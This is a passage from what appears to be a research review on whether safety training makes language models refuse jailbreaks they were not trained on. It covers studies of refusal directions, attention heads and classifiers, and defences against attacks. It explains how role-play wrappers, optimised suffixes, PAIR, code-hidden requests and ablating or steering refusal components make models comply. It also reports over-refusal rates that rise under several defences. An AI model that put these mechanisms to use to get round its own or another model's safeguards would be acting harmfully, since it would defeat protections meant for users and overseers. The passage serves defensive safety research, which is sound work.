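If the old column space had all 192 dimensions, the sine of the angle between it and a random direction would nearly always be between 0.84 and 0.89. The true chance level is somewhat higher because Jain and colleagues count only the directions needed to reach 99% of the old matrix's energy. If 150 directions were enough, the chance level would be about 0.90.

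A random update would therefore also give a sine near 0.9, so such a value would show that safety training did not favour the old output directions, but not that it avoided them. The comparison with the control, which had ordinary instruction training, is stronger evidence because the control's values were much lower. But a sine cannot exceed 1, so a large gap would mean that the control's values are below what a random update would give. The difference may therefore arise mainly because ordinary fine-tuning reuses the old output directions.

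The control also doesn't rule out the possibility that learning any new fixed reply sends the update in new directions, even if the reply has nothing to do with harm. Safety training taught the model to repeat a null token, while the control taught it to follow instructions as before. Training a third model to give a fixed reply to some harmless prompts would test this explanation.

### Where the studies conflict

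Wei and colleagues' results are mostly compatible with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, although their conclusions seem opposite. Both groups found that the directions most important for safety also matter for other abilities. Wei and colleagues then subtracted the shared part and found a remainder that refusal depends on. Ponkshe and colleagues didn't do this, so their experiments don't rule out such a remainder. Their claim that no linear subspace is specific to safety therefore goes further than their evidence.

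The two groups also used different tests: removing a direction shows whether an existing model needs it to refuse, while projecting a new update onto it shows whether later training acts through it. The freezing experiment suggests that these tests can give different results. One could compare the findings directly by applying the projections of Ponkshe and colleagues to the directions that Wei and colleagues isolated. If those directions are specific to safety, the part of a harmful update that lies along them should make the model much more harmful, while the corresponding part of a maths update should improve its maths very little.

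Researchers disagree about how fine-tuning weakens safety. Perin and colleagues say that it counteracts the top few directions of the safety update. Ponkshe and colleagues tested something close to this on Llama-2 7B by keeping only the part of a harmful update that lies in the top 1% of alignment directions, or about 40 per matrix. This part raised the harm score from 1.74 to 1.81, while the full update raised it to 3.41. Almost all of the damage therefore depended on changes outside those directions.

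The studies used different safety training and different harmful data, so this evidence doesn't decisively refute Perin and colleagues' explanation. But the protection they achieved could occur even if the explanation is wrong. Strengthening the top directions could simply make the model more inclined to refuse, and later training would have to overcome that inclination whichever directions it used. To settle the question, researchers could take one of their fine-tuned models and undo only the change that fine-tuning made along the top six directions. If the explanation is right, most of the refusals should return.

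## Do successful jailbreaks look harmless inside the model?

If safety training fails because the weight update barely responds to disguised requests, a successful jailbreak should produce activations similar to those of a harmless prompt. Jain and colleagues' clusters fit this prediction, and *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) describes successful attacks as moving harmful prompts towards the harmless ones. If models instead recognise harm but fail to refuse, the activations should still represent the harm when an attack succeeds, and only the refusal signal should be missing.

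These predictions concern the attacks that succeed, so testing them requires the model's real answers and a comparison of successful attacks with failed ones. A score that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones isn't enough to choose between them, because the model refuses many of the harmful prompts in a typical test.

### Matched requests and real answers

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each written both plainly and inside one of five wrappers, such as role-play or a claim to be doing academic research. Llama-3.1-8B answered all 400 prompts, and Llama Guard 3 judged whether the answers were harmful.

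To compute a harm score, Luo and colleagues insert three trained vectors near the start of the prompt and record how much attention the last position of the prompt gives them in each of 20 attention heads. A classifier trained on 2,000 other prompts, half of them harmful, turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. The vectors are always in the same place, so a wrapper doesn't change where the measurement is made. The model wrote its answers without these vectors in the prompt.

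| | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| AUROC, harmful against harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC, successful against failed harmful requests | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The wrappers raised the number of harmful answers from 5 to 27 out of 100. They also made harm harder to detect. A random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one 93.6% of the time in plain form, but only 80.3% of the time in wrapped form. Luo and colleagues' reported averages imply that wrapping lowered the scores of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised the scores of harmless ones by about 0.03.

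The last row leaves out the harmless requests and compares the 27 successful attacks with the 73 failed ones. Of the 1,971 possible pairs of one success and one failure, the successful attack had the higher harm score in only 22% (95% interval 10.9% to 34.3%). This is well below the 50% expected by chance, so successful attacks tended to have lower harm scores than failed ones.

Luo and colleagues repeated the test with other measurements, including one that inserts nothing into the prompt, and got values between 0.145 and 0.248. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, classed only 14 of the 27 answers as harmful, but the value with its labels was also 0.220. The results on other models are less informative. The value for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.078, using a score computed from its own attention, but it was based on only ten successful jailbreaks. The value for Mistral 7B was 0.470, but that model had already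 answered 68% of the plain harmful requests, so the wrappers had little room to raise the rate.

The reversal matters when such a score is used as a filter. With a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts, the filter stopped 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that worked. It cut harmful answers from 27 to 23, but 35% of the attacks it let through got a harmful answer, compared with 27% of all attacks without the filter.

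### Less harmful than the failures

A successful attack can score lower than failed attacks and still look harmful. Suppose two harmless requests score 0.1 and 0.2, two successful attacks score 0.4 and 0.5, and two failed attacks score 0.8 and 0.9. The score then separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for predicting which attacks succeed is 0.

The wrapped requests in the audit could resemble this example or be closer to Jain and colleagues' account, because the figure of 0.803 is a weighted average over the 27 successes and the 73 failures. If the failures outscored harmless requests 90% of the time, the successes did so about 54% of the time and were almost indistinguishable from harmless requests. If the failures outscored them 85% of the time, the successes did so about 68% of the time, and some sign of harm remained.

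*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a third possibility, which is that in models that take both images and text, the representations of successful jailbreaks occupy a separate region from those of both harmless prompts and the harmful prompts that the model refused.

The low score may not be why the attacks succeed. The ranking is also reversed for plain requests, so the wrappers didn't create the reversal, although the result for plain requests rests on only five harmful answers. Some requests may be milder than others. A mild request would tend to score low and get an answer, even if the score measured nothing that the model uses to decide whether to answer.

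Among previously refused requests, the change in score from wrapping barely predicted which would get a harmful answer (AUROC 0.421). This suggests that disguise isn't the whole explanation, because if it were, the requests whose scores fell most should have been the ones that succeeded. However, a lower wrapped score was still associated with success after Luo and colleagues controlled for the request's plain score, its plain outcome and the type of wrapper. Differences between wrappers explain part of the pattern, since the reversal is weaker, at 0.333, when each request is compared with the average for its own wrapper.

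The reversal also depends on the attack. Luo and colleagues tried seven stronger attacks on Llama. The AUROC for success was about 0.19 for optimised suffixes and 0.20 for AutoDAN, the automated rewriting attack. It was 0.48 for prompts that contain many example answers and for PAIR, which uses another model to rewrite prompts, so the harm score gave almost no information about whether these two attacks succeeded.

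### Predicting success from the activations

Luo and colleagues then trained a new classifier on the same kind of attention measurements to predict each attack's outcome. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on wrapped harmful requests that were not in its training data, and 0.875 when the type of wrapper was also new. A predictor based only on each wrapper's success rate reached about 0.77.

The model always chose its most likely next token in these tests, so the prompt fully determined the answer, and some information about whether the jailbreak would succeed had to be present inside the model. The result is informative because a fairly simple classifier can extract this information before the model writes anything, and a score trained on harm does not capture it.

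With only 27 successes, the exact values are uncertain. Under the second judge's labels, the 0.930 fell to 0.883, and there were too few successes to tell whether the classifier had learned anything beyond which wrappers work. On a more varied set of 350 attack prompts, the AUROC was 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt.

An earlier and much broader test gave less encouraging results for new attacks. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests. In five open models, they trained probes, which are classifiers that take activations as input, to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attack would succeed. With every type of attack in the training data, accuracy was above 80% in three models and at least 70% in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

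Kirch and colleagues then trained the probes with each of the ten most successful attacks left out in turn, and tested them on the missing attack. Accuracy averaged under 70% in most cases and often fell below chance. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety fine-tuning, on which the probes transferred better. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks work through different features of the prompt, though they accept that there might be a shared feature their probes can't detect.

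This is compatible with the 0.875. Luo and colleagues' five wrappers are all short framings in ordinary English, so leaving one out is a mild test. Kirch and colleagues' attacks range from long lists of examples to altered spelling. Unlike AUROC, accuracy also depends on where the threshold is set, so a probe could rank a new attack's prompts fairly well and still have poor accuracy.

Detectors trained to recognise harm or attacks have a similar problem. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested four of them on twelve attack families. Some detectors had a high AUROC for a family but caught few of its prompts at a threshold that kept false alarms low. Changing a detector's reference examples to improve detection of one family could make it worse at detecting others. Differences between models add to the difficulty. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* found that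 a direction associated with acceptance in one model transferred poorly to others.

### The request and the start of the answer

The harm signal can be strong at one position in a prompt and weak at another. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) compared the signal at the words of the request with the signal at the template tokens that introduce the answer. They matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and put both into four role-play wrappers. The wrappers cut refusal rates on harmful requests from 41–99% (depending on the model and benchmark) to at most about 10%.

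Let r be the difference of means, harmful minus harmless, for plain requests, and let δ be the same difference for wrapped requests. The share of the original contrast that survives in the wrapper is

(δ · r) / ‖r‖²

If r is (4, 0) and δ is (3, 1), the share is 12/16, or 0.75.

When the model refused a request in plain form but did not refuse it in the wrapper, the share in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. A researcher who measures a few tokens after the request, as Jain and colleagues did, could therefore conclude that the prompt looks almost harmless, even though measuring at the request would suggest that harm is still visible.

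When the model still refused inside the wrapper, the share of the contrast remaining at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. Most of the contrast had faded even when the attack failed, so successful and failed attacks differed only in how much it faded. The plain prompts for Llama and Qwen included a short system message that the wrapped prompts lacked, but Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition.

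Some of the contrast at the request survives because, as with prefilling, later text can't alter the activations on the request's words. The wrappers end with a list of tasks and rules after the request. Adding this list to a prompt that already had the fictional scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 53.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour can change while the harm signal at the request stays fixed.

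A weak contrast at the start of the answer can still be easy to detect, because a classifier can use a small difference if it is consistent. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of an answer in parallel. A classifier applied to the answer positions gave a median harm score of 0.998 to harmful requests that the model went on to answer, and 0.008 to harmless requests that it refused. Some of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.9, so the classifier may be partly detecting refusal.

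### Attention heads that stay active

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured how much each attention head in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B contributed to the refusal direction. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept only matched pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the same request inside a jailbreak prompt. This left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

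About 20 attention heads in each model, mostly in the earliest layers, contributed much less to refusal under attack than on plain harmful requests. Another 17 to 19, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more. Overall activity along the refusal direction in the middle layers fell only to 56% of its level on plain requests in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3.

Yin and colleagues tested whether the early heads matter by pushing the output of eight of them away from refusal while the model processed plain harmful requests. The share of requests that got harmful answers rose from about zero to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. The same change to about 20 random heads gave 4.0% and 10.2%. Changing a few early heads in this way is enough to make these models comply with most of these requests, but real attacks may also work in other ways.

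Whether the surviving activity represents harm is less clear. The words of the request affected the early and middle-layer heads about equally, but the words of the wrapper lowered the early heads' contribution by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the middle-layer heads' contribution by about the same amount. The middle-layer heads may therefore be responding largely to the wrapper, like some of the directions that Pan and colleagues found. Testing harmless requests inside the same wrappers would help show whether these heads respond to harm or to the wrapper, but the harmless prompts in this analysis were ordinary instructions.

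Yin and colleagues also built a detector from a broader set of activations that differ between harmful and harmless prompts. On one set of adversarial prompts, it scored 0.907 out of 1 for Qwen 7B on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Judging the prompts by whether the model refused them scored only 0.483, so harm was detectable in many prompts that the model didn't refuse. This may not hold against every attacker, since *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a harm probe that caught most plain harmful requests but none of those altered by an adaptive attack.

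### Safety features that other features hold down

An attack might also work by keeping a safety feature inactive. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) looked for such features with transcoders, which approximate an MLP block as a sum of many features. Around 99% of the features are zero on any given prompt. Some are zero because nothing in the prompt activates them, and others because active features suppress them.

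Their score, the counterfactual activation potential, multiplies three quantities for each feature f:

CAP(f) = z_α(f) · z_γ(f) · SC(f)

The drive, α, is the dot product of the residual stream with the feature's input direction, and measures how strongly the prompt pushes the feature to activate. The suppression, γ, is the sum of the activations of all features that push this feature down, each weighted by its connection strength. The z means that a value is standardised across the model's candidate features to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. SC is the share of refused prompts that the model answers harmfully when the feature is set to zero. The top Qwen3-8B feature has values of 1.42, 1.20 and 0.499, which give a score of 0.85.

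Swain and Dutta intend the score to be high only when all three quantities are high, but the standardised terms can be negative, and the product of two negative terms is positive. One Gemma-3 4B feature scores 0.353 with a drive of −0.719 and a suppression of −0.684, both below average. A high score therefore doesn't by itself show that a feature is strongly suppressed, and the direct measurements taken during attacks are more informative.

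Swain and Dutta used PAIR to rewrite refused requests until the model answered them. In Qwen3-8B, suppression of the two highest-scoring features more than tripled, and their activation fell by 60% and 55%. The largest change was in Qwen3-1.7B, where suppression of one feature quadrupled and its activation fell by 80%. Other features did not follow this pattern. In Gemma-3 4B, the feature whose removal overturned the most refusals (82.5%) became 16% more active under attack. A researcher could therefore find that safety features stay active during a jailbreak or that they become less active, depending on which features the researcher examines.

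They also raised the activity of a feature's suppressors on refused prompts without changing the prompt. At eight times the suppressors' normal activity, the feature's activation fell by 42% on average and the model answered 29% of the requests harmfully, compared with 5% when random features from the same layers were amplified. This is evidence that the suppressors help cause harmful answers, but they also affect many other features, so the change in behaviour may not have come through the feature under study.

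The reverse experiment mostly failed. In Gemma-2 2B, Swain and Dutta returned one feature at a time to its level on the original refused prompt, and the model refused again in only 27 of 182 cases. Losing one feature can be enough to prevent a refusal, but restoring it is rarely enough to bring the refusal back, presumably because the attack has changed others too. (Gemma-2 2B is a base model that tends to continue text, so its refusals may differ from those of a safety-trained model.)

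### From correlation to cause

For PAIR, the answer depends heavily on what is measured. Luo and colleagues' attention score hardly distinguished PAIR's successes from its failures. Swain and Dutta found that PAIR suppressed some safety features but not others. Chua and colleagues measured a low harm signal but a high refusal signal in prompts that PAIR had rewritten.

These readings alone don't show that the signal controls the answer. Kirch and colleagues tested this by using their probes to shift the activations. Harmful answers became more common when they shifted the activations towards predicted success and less common when they shifted them towards predicted failure, with little change in general knowledge scores. The probes had therefore found features that affect compliance, even though those features didn't carry over well to new attacks.

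Chowdhury and colleagues added back the contrast that the role-play wrappers had removed at the start of the answer. With the best settings, the model again refused every request, but these were the same requests they had used to compute the contrast. In a related test on separate requests, they shifted the activations to cancel the effect of the fictional scenario. This also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The start of the answer clearly influences refusal, but these edits didn't restore the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

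Even a complete return to refusal doesn't necessarily show that an intervention restored information about harm. In a prefilling attack, Kwon replaced the activation at the start of the answer with the average from harmful prompts, and the model refused every request. It also refused every request when the replacement was the average from harmless prompts. Apparently, any large enough change to the activation stopped the model from continuing the prefilled text, whether or not the change carried information about harm.

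## Does refusal extend to kinds of attack left out of training?

The most direct test of generalisation is to train a model to refuse, leaving whole attack families out of the training data, and then measure how often the omitted attacks still succeed. This test doesn't require access to the model's activations.

A good result is convincing only if the test attacks are of a kind left out of training, the attacker can adapt to the trained model, and over-refusal does not rise. None of the training methods described so far clearly meets all three conditions. Recovery training left Gemma-2-9B as vulnerable to AutoDAN as before, the tests of consistency training on Gemini mixed familiar wrappers with new ones, and nobody has tested HARC against attackers who know how it works.

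To count as new in kind, an attack must use a new type of wrapper, since a new topic is an easier test. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* reports that, for models that take images as well as text, a defence built from jailbreaks in one category of harm worked on four others, with success rates within 1.8 percentage points of the standard version's.

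### Training on plain requests alone

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, trained a defence on plain harmful requests and tested it on jailbreaks. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It selects 20% of the attention heads and multiplies the output of each by a positive number α, which depends on the prompt:

α = exp[log 5 · tanh(z)], with z = q·w/√d + b

Here q is the head's query, the vector that determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and d is the length of that vector. Training sets w and b for each head. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, α lies between 1/5 and 5. A head's output is unchanged when z = 0 and is multiplied by about 2.2 when tanh(z) = 0.5. The scaling applies only while the model processes the prompt, but it affects the answer because later tokens draw on the prompt.

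Five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters each learned from 15 harmful requests paired with refusals and 15 harmless ones paired with the model's own normal answers. The models rejected an average of 96.44% of harmful test prompts when all the harmful examples were plain requests, and 96.58% when the harmful examples were a mixture of plain requests, jailbreaks written by people and optimised suffixes. Over-refusal was 10.3% and 10.1% respectively.

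Without the defence, the models already rejected 71.2% of these prompts and over-refused 8.6% of the time. The table shows the percentage of prompts rejected for four of the nine kinds of test prompt, averaged over the five models. In the last column, the attacker worked directly against the defended model.

| Kind of prompt | No defence | Trained on plain requests | Same, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
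| Plain harmful request | 90.4 | 99.3 | not applicable |
| Jailbreak written by people | 57.2 | 94.4 | not tested |
| Optimised suffix | 69.5 | 95.6 | 88.9 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 48.9 | 93.8 | 81.5 |

PAIR succeeded on 6% of requests when it reused prompts developed on the undefended models, but on 18% when it could refine them on the defended ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded 28.5% of the time with no defence, 1.7% with the defence and reused prompts, and 21.7% with the defence and refined prompts, so adaptation removed about three quarters of the protection.

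The test attacks are also less varied than one would expect from nine kinds. One kind is the plain request, and six are different ways of searching for a string of tokens that breaks the model. None involves translations, ciphers or requests hidden in code. Obidov and colleagues also tuned the method's settings on a small set of prompts that included human-written jailbreaks and optimised suffixes, so these two families were not entirely new. The developers of the five models may also have used jailbreaks in their safety training.

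Even so, the result counts against the strict coverage view that a model can refuse only the phrasings in its training data. If that were true, training on 15 plain requests should have given little protection against PAIR or human-written jailbreaks. The models apparently already had most of the information they needed to refuse, and rescaling some heads gave that information more influence. This fits the view that models recognise harm but fail to refuse. The scaling also worked better when it depended on the prompt. With the mixed training examples, using a fixed factor for each head reduced the rejection rate from 96.6% to 82.9%.

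Plain and mixed training scored nearly the same partly by luck. On human-written jailbreaks, the DeepSeek model rejected 93.2% after plain training but only 72.8% after mixed training, even though the mixture included five such jailbreaks. With so few examples, the result can depend heavily on which ones the researchers use.

It is also unclear whether ordinary safety fine-tuning could generalise this well from plain requests. Obidov and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning only on the mixed examples, and fine-tuning on 30 examples damaged the models so badly that they helpfully answered just 24.6% of ordinary harmless instructions.

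### Refusing without the refusal direction

Another way to avoid training on particular jailbreaks is to imitate their effect inside the model. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, started from the observation that jailbreaks weaken the activation along the refusal direction. During safety fine-tuning, they randomly removed that direction and trained the model to refuse anyway. For a refusal direction r of length 1, the activation h at a given layer and token becomes

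h′ = h − QM(r·h)r

Q is drawn once for each layer, and M once for each token at each layer. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.5, the removal happens at a quarter of all positions on average. A model that relied on this direction alone would keep failing on its training examples, so training should make it use other features as well.

The harmful training data consisted of 2,000 requests, some followed by the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, as in recovery training. None of the requests were hidden in code. The table shows the success rate, in per cent, of attacks that hide requests in code after three kinds of training on the same data.

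| Model | Untreated | Plain refusals | With harmful openings | With openings and removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 87.1 | 58.8 | 46.7 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 49.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 89.6 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.5 | 77.5 | 92.5 | 73.5 |

Removing the refusal direction during training reduced Llama-3's and Gemma's failures on an unfamiliar attack from frequent to almost none. The training also helped against requests translated into other languages, which succeeded against the untrained Llama-3 20% to 29% of the time, depending on the language, and less than 1% after training.

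The result on Llama-3 is hard to reconcile with Chua and colleagues' finding that, in Llama-3.1, requests hidden in code resemble harmless requests on both the harmfulness and the refusal signal. If the model had no usable information about the harm, training on plain requests could hardly have taught it to refuse these attacks selectively. Either the information lies along other directions, or the trained model has become more likely to refuse unusual prompts in general. Testing it on harmless requests in the same code format would distinguish these explanations, but Xie and colleagues report no such test.

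Mistral is a clear exception. It had received little safety training and answered 36.7% of plain harmful requests, so the researchers had to train it to refuse before they could find a refusal direction. It may not have learned to connect requests in code with harm, in which case training it to refuse without that direction would not help.

Xie and colleagues also varied p on Llama-3. All the figures below except p are percentages, and the first three columns after p show attack success.

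| p | Code | Optimised suffix | Refusal direction removed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 34.0 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 22.0 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

The third row raises a problem for the method's explanation. At p = 0.3, the code attack almost never works, yet an attacker who removes the refusal direction still gets harmful answers 73.5% of the time, so the model still depends on that direction. Its resistance to the code attack must come from something else, perhaps from a stronger signal along the same direction.

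Over-refusal rises steadily with p, by 3.5 percentage points at 0.3 and by 8.5 at 0.5, the setting that Xie and colleagues recommend. These figures may be too low, because the training data included 500 harmless prompts from the two benchmarks that also supplied the over-refusal test. No figure is given for the untreated models, so the comparison shows the effect of the removal but not of the training as a whole. Mistral, on which the code attack still worked, had the lowest over-refusal, at 8.5%. The rate was about 30% on Llama-3 and Gemma, so a general tendency to refuse may explain part of their resistance.

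Xie and colleagues adapted one attack to each trained model by recomputing the refusal direction and removing it. This produced harmful answers 0.2% of the time on Llama-3 but 36.9% of the time on Llama-2. They did not test attacks that rewrite the request in response to the trained model's answers, the kind that weakened AttentionSwitch most.

### How harmless material could dilute a safety signal

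*RAPO* uses a simple mathematical model to explain why complicated wrappers work, and why reasoning before the answer might help. In it, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, treat a prompt as an average of k + 1 concepts. (Zeming Wei, the lead author, is not one of the Weis behind *Jailbroken* and the pruning study.) Each concept is a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the others:

x₀ = (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_k) / (k + 1)

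The harmful goal is c₀, and the rest is harmless material such as a story or a programming task. The model's safety mechanism is a vector w with w·c₀ = δ and w·c_i = 0 for all the harmless concepts, so the prompt gets a safety score of

w·x₀ = δ / (k + 1)

A plain request (k = 0) scores δ. One piece of harmless material (k = 1) reduces the score to δ/2, and four pieces (k = 4) reduce it to δ/5. With δ = 0.5, the scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1.

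Wei and colleagues assume that the model refuses only if the score is at least δ, so adding a single harmless concept is enough to make it comply. Real models refuse many requests wrapped this way, but the idea still holds if the threshold is lower. With a threshold of δ/3, the model would refuse requests with up to two harmless concepts (k = 2) and comply with those that have more.

However, the formula exaggerates the dilution. Averaging perpendicular vectors also shortens the result to a length of 1/√(k + 1), and transformers rescale their activations before each block. If the prompt vector is rescaled to length 1, its score is δ/√(k + 1), so four pieces of harmless material leave 45% of the signal rather than 20%. Real wrappers may also do more than dilute the signal. Yin and colleagues found that the words of a wrapper reduced some attention heads' contribution to refusal, which a concept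 with w·c_i = 0 cannot do.

Reasoning enters the model as a way to strengthen w. Each sentence that identifies the goal as harmful acts like a training example, and after t such sentences the score is

[δ + ηt(1 − δ)] / (k + 1)

where η is a constant that sets the effect of each sentence. For the score to reach δ again, the model needs

t ≥ kδ / [η(1 − δ)]

If δ and η are both 0.5, this is 2k sentences, so none for the plain request, two for k = 1 and eight for k = 4. Wei and colleagues conclude that the amount of safety reasoning should grow in proportion to the attack's complexity.

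That conclusion depends on a simplification. The formula adds up t corrections, all computed from the original w. If each correction took the earlier ones into account, w·c₀ would approach 1 and the score could never exceed 1/(k + 1). For k = 4 the limit is 0.2, so no amount of reasoning would reach the threshold of 0.5. The conclusion also depends on the reasoning identifying the harmful goal, which a good disguise makes difficult.

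Wei and colleagues found that refusals come with more reasoning about safety. On the most complex of three levels of attack, sentences about safety made up 24.8% of a small Qwen model's reasoning when it refused and 6.4% when it complied. But they identified these sentences by words such as "harm", "cannot" and "avoid", which a model about to refuse would tend to use anyway.

### Results for reasoning models

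RAPO is also a training method based on this idea. The model first learns to begin its reasoning with a safety assessment, which is longer for more complex prompts. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for making the assessment a suitable length, and for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones helpfully. The table shows attack success on two benchmarks and over-refusal, in per cent.

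| Model | WildJailbreak, before | After | SorryBench, before | After | Over-refusal, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3 | 7.4 | 16.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.9 | 15.8 | 49.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 68.7 | 5.6 | 31.2 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

The improvement on WildJailbreak is weak evidence of generalisation, because 300 of the training prompts come from the same research project as that benchmark. SorryBench is a better test, and attacks succeeded less often there too. Over-refusal rose in all three models, by 2.4 to 8.8 percentage points.

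Wei and colleagues also attacked the smaller models with two adaptive methods, PAIR and a related one that explores several rewritings at once. These attacks succeeded 14% to 19% of the time. When the same requests were made plainly, the Qwen model never gave a harmful answer and the DeepSeek model gave one 9% of the time. The attacker was a Qwen model with only 1.7 billion parameters, so a stronger one might well succeed more often.

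Linking reasoning length to complexity contributes only a small part of the gain. On Qwen3-1.7B, the initial supervised stage reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 70.9% to 36.1%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the reply reduced it to 22.3%, and rewarding the assessment as well reduced it to 15.8%.

Another approach is to have the model make its safety decision before it reasons. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, found that DeepSeek-R1 models were much safer with their reasoning switched off. They trained a small classifier to imitate a safer model's decisions. They then trained the reasoning model so that a linear classifier could predict the same decisions from its activations on the prompt, before any reasoning. The finished model runs without either classifier.

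The most informative comparison used the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 64.4% of the time against the original model, 53.6% after supervised training alone, and 18.8% when training also acted on the activations. Training the model only on what to write therefore reduced successful attacks much less than also changing how it represents the prompt.

The gain doesn't show that refusal extends to new attack families, because the training data contained about 5,000 harmful prompts that GPT-5 had written in varied attack styles. The attackers also couldn't adapt, since Chen and colleagues used PAIR prompts and optimised suffixes transferred from other models. Refusals of ordinary harmless instructions rose in four of six models, to at most 13.8%, and fell in the other two.

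### A separate classifier has the same problem

Some developers put a separate classifier in front of the model to block harmful requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

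The two sets are not directly comparable, because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. This difference matters little for Qwen3Guard. The reported figures imply that it caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts and 29% of the harmful new ones. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the difference explains nearly all of the drop in accuracy from 51.1% to 24.8%, because the model caught about 22% of harmful prompts in the public set and 19% in the new one. Young singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best at generalising because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but its accuracy had little room to fall because it did little better than guessing on the public prompts.

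The drop for Qwen3Guard is relevant to refusal training because two of the usual explanations don't apply to it. A classifier gives only a verdict, so it has no long answer in which safety could fade after the first few tokens. It also has no helpfulness objective that could compete with safety. The remaining explanation is that it learned what harmful prompts typically look like rather than what they mean.

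Some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about what is harmful. Young wrote the new prompts, many of which present a request as ordinary business or research. In one example, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a database, which many people would consider harmless without more context. The prompts were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to a particular classifier could probably do better still.

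### Frontier models and their classifiers

Leading commercial models combine trained refusal with separate classifiers, so a low attack success rate can come from either. With Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, Anthropic introduced classifiers that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. Anthropic's system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. But the name *Fable 5.1* refers to the model together with its classifiers, so this finding does not measure how well the model's trained refusals generalise. It also does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

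Some over-refusal now comes from the classifiers instead of the model. According to the system card, they still block some harmless or borderline requests because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin. They do so less often than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but are more likely to intervene than Claude Opus 5's.

This makes changes between versions hard to interpret. In the red-team study of persuasion attacks, Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. The cause might be less strict classifiers, differences in how the two models were trained to refuse, or both.

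People can disagree about whether a jailbreak has even occurred. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for jailbreak severity, which could make such claims easier to compare.

According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card, Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 without the added classifiers. Anthropic could therefore separate the two kinds of protection by running the same attacks on both. The results for Mythos would show how often the model itself refuses, and comparing them with Fable's would show how much the classifiers contribute. To test generalisation this way, Anthropic would also have to say which attack families it used in safety training.

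## Measurements that would tell a generalising update from a narrow one

Six measurements can together show whether a safety update generalises and, if it doesn't, which of the four explanations fits best. A researcher who safety-trains an open model can make all six, because they have the weights from before and after training and know which attacks the training data contained. People who test a commercial product from outside can count the attacks that succeed, but they can rarely tell why the others failed.

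### Prompts and control models

The researcher needs four prompts for each topic: a plain harmful request, the same request in a jailbreak wrapper, a harmless request, and that harmless request in the same wrapper. Without the last prompt, the researcher can't distinguish a model that refuses harmful requests from one that refuses anything in the wrapper.

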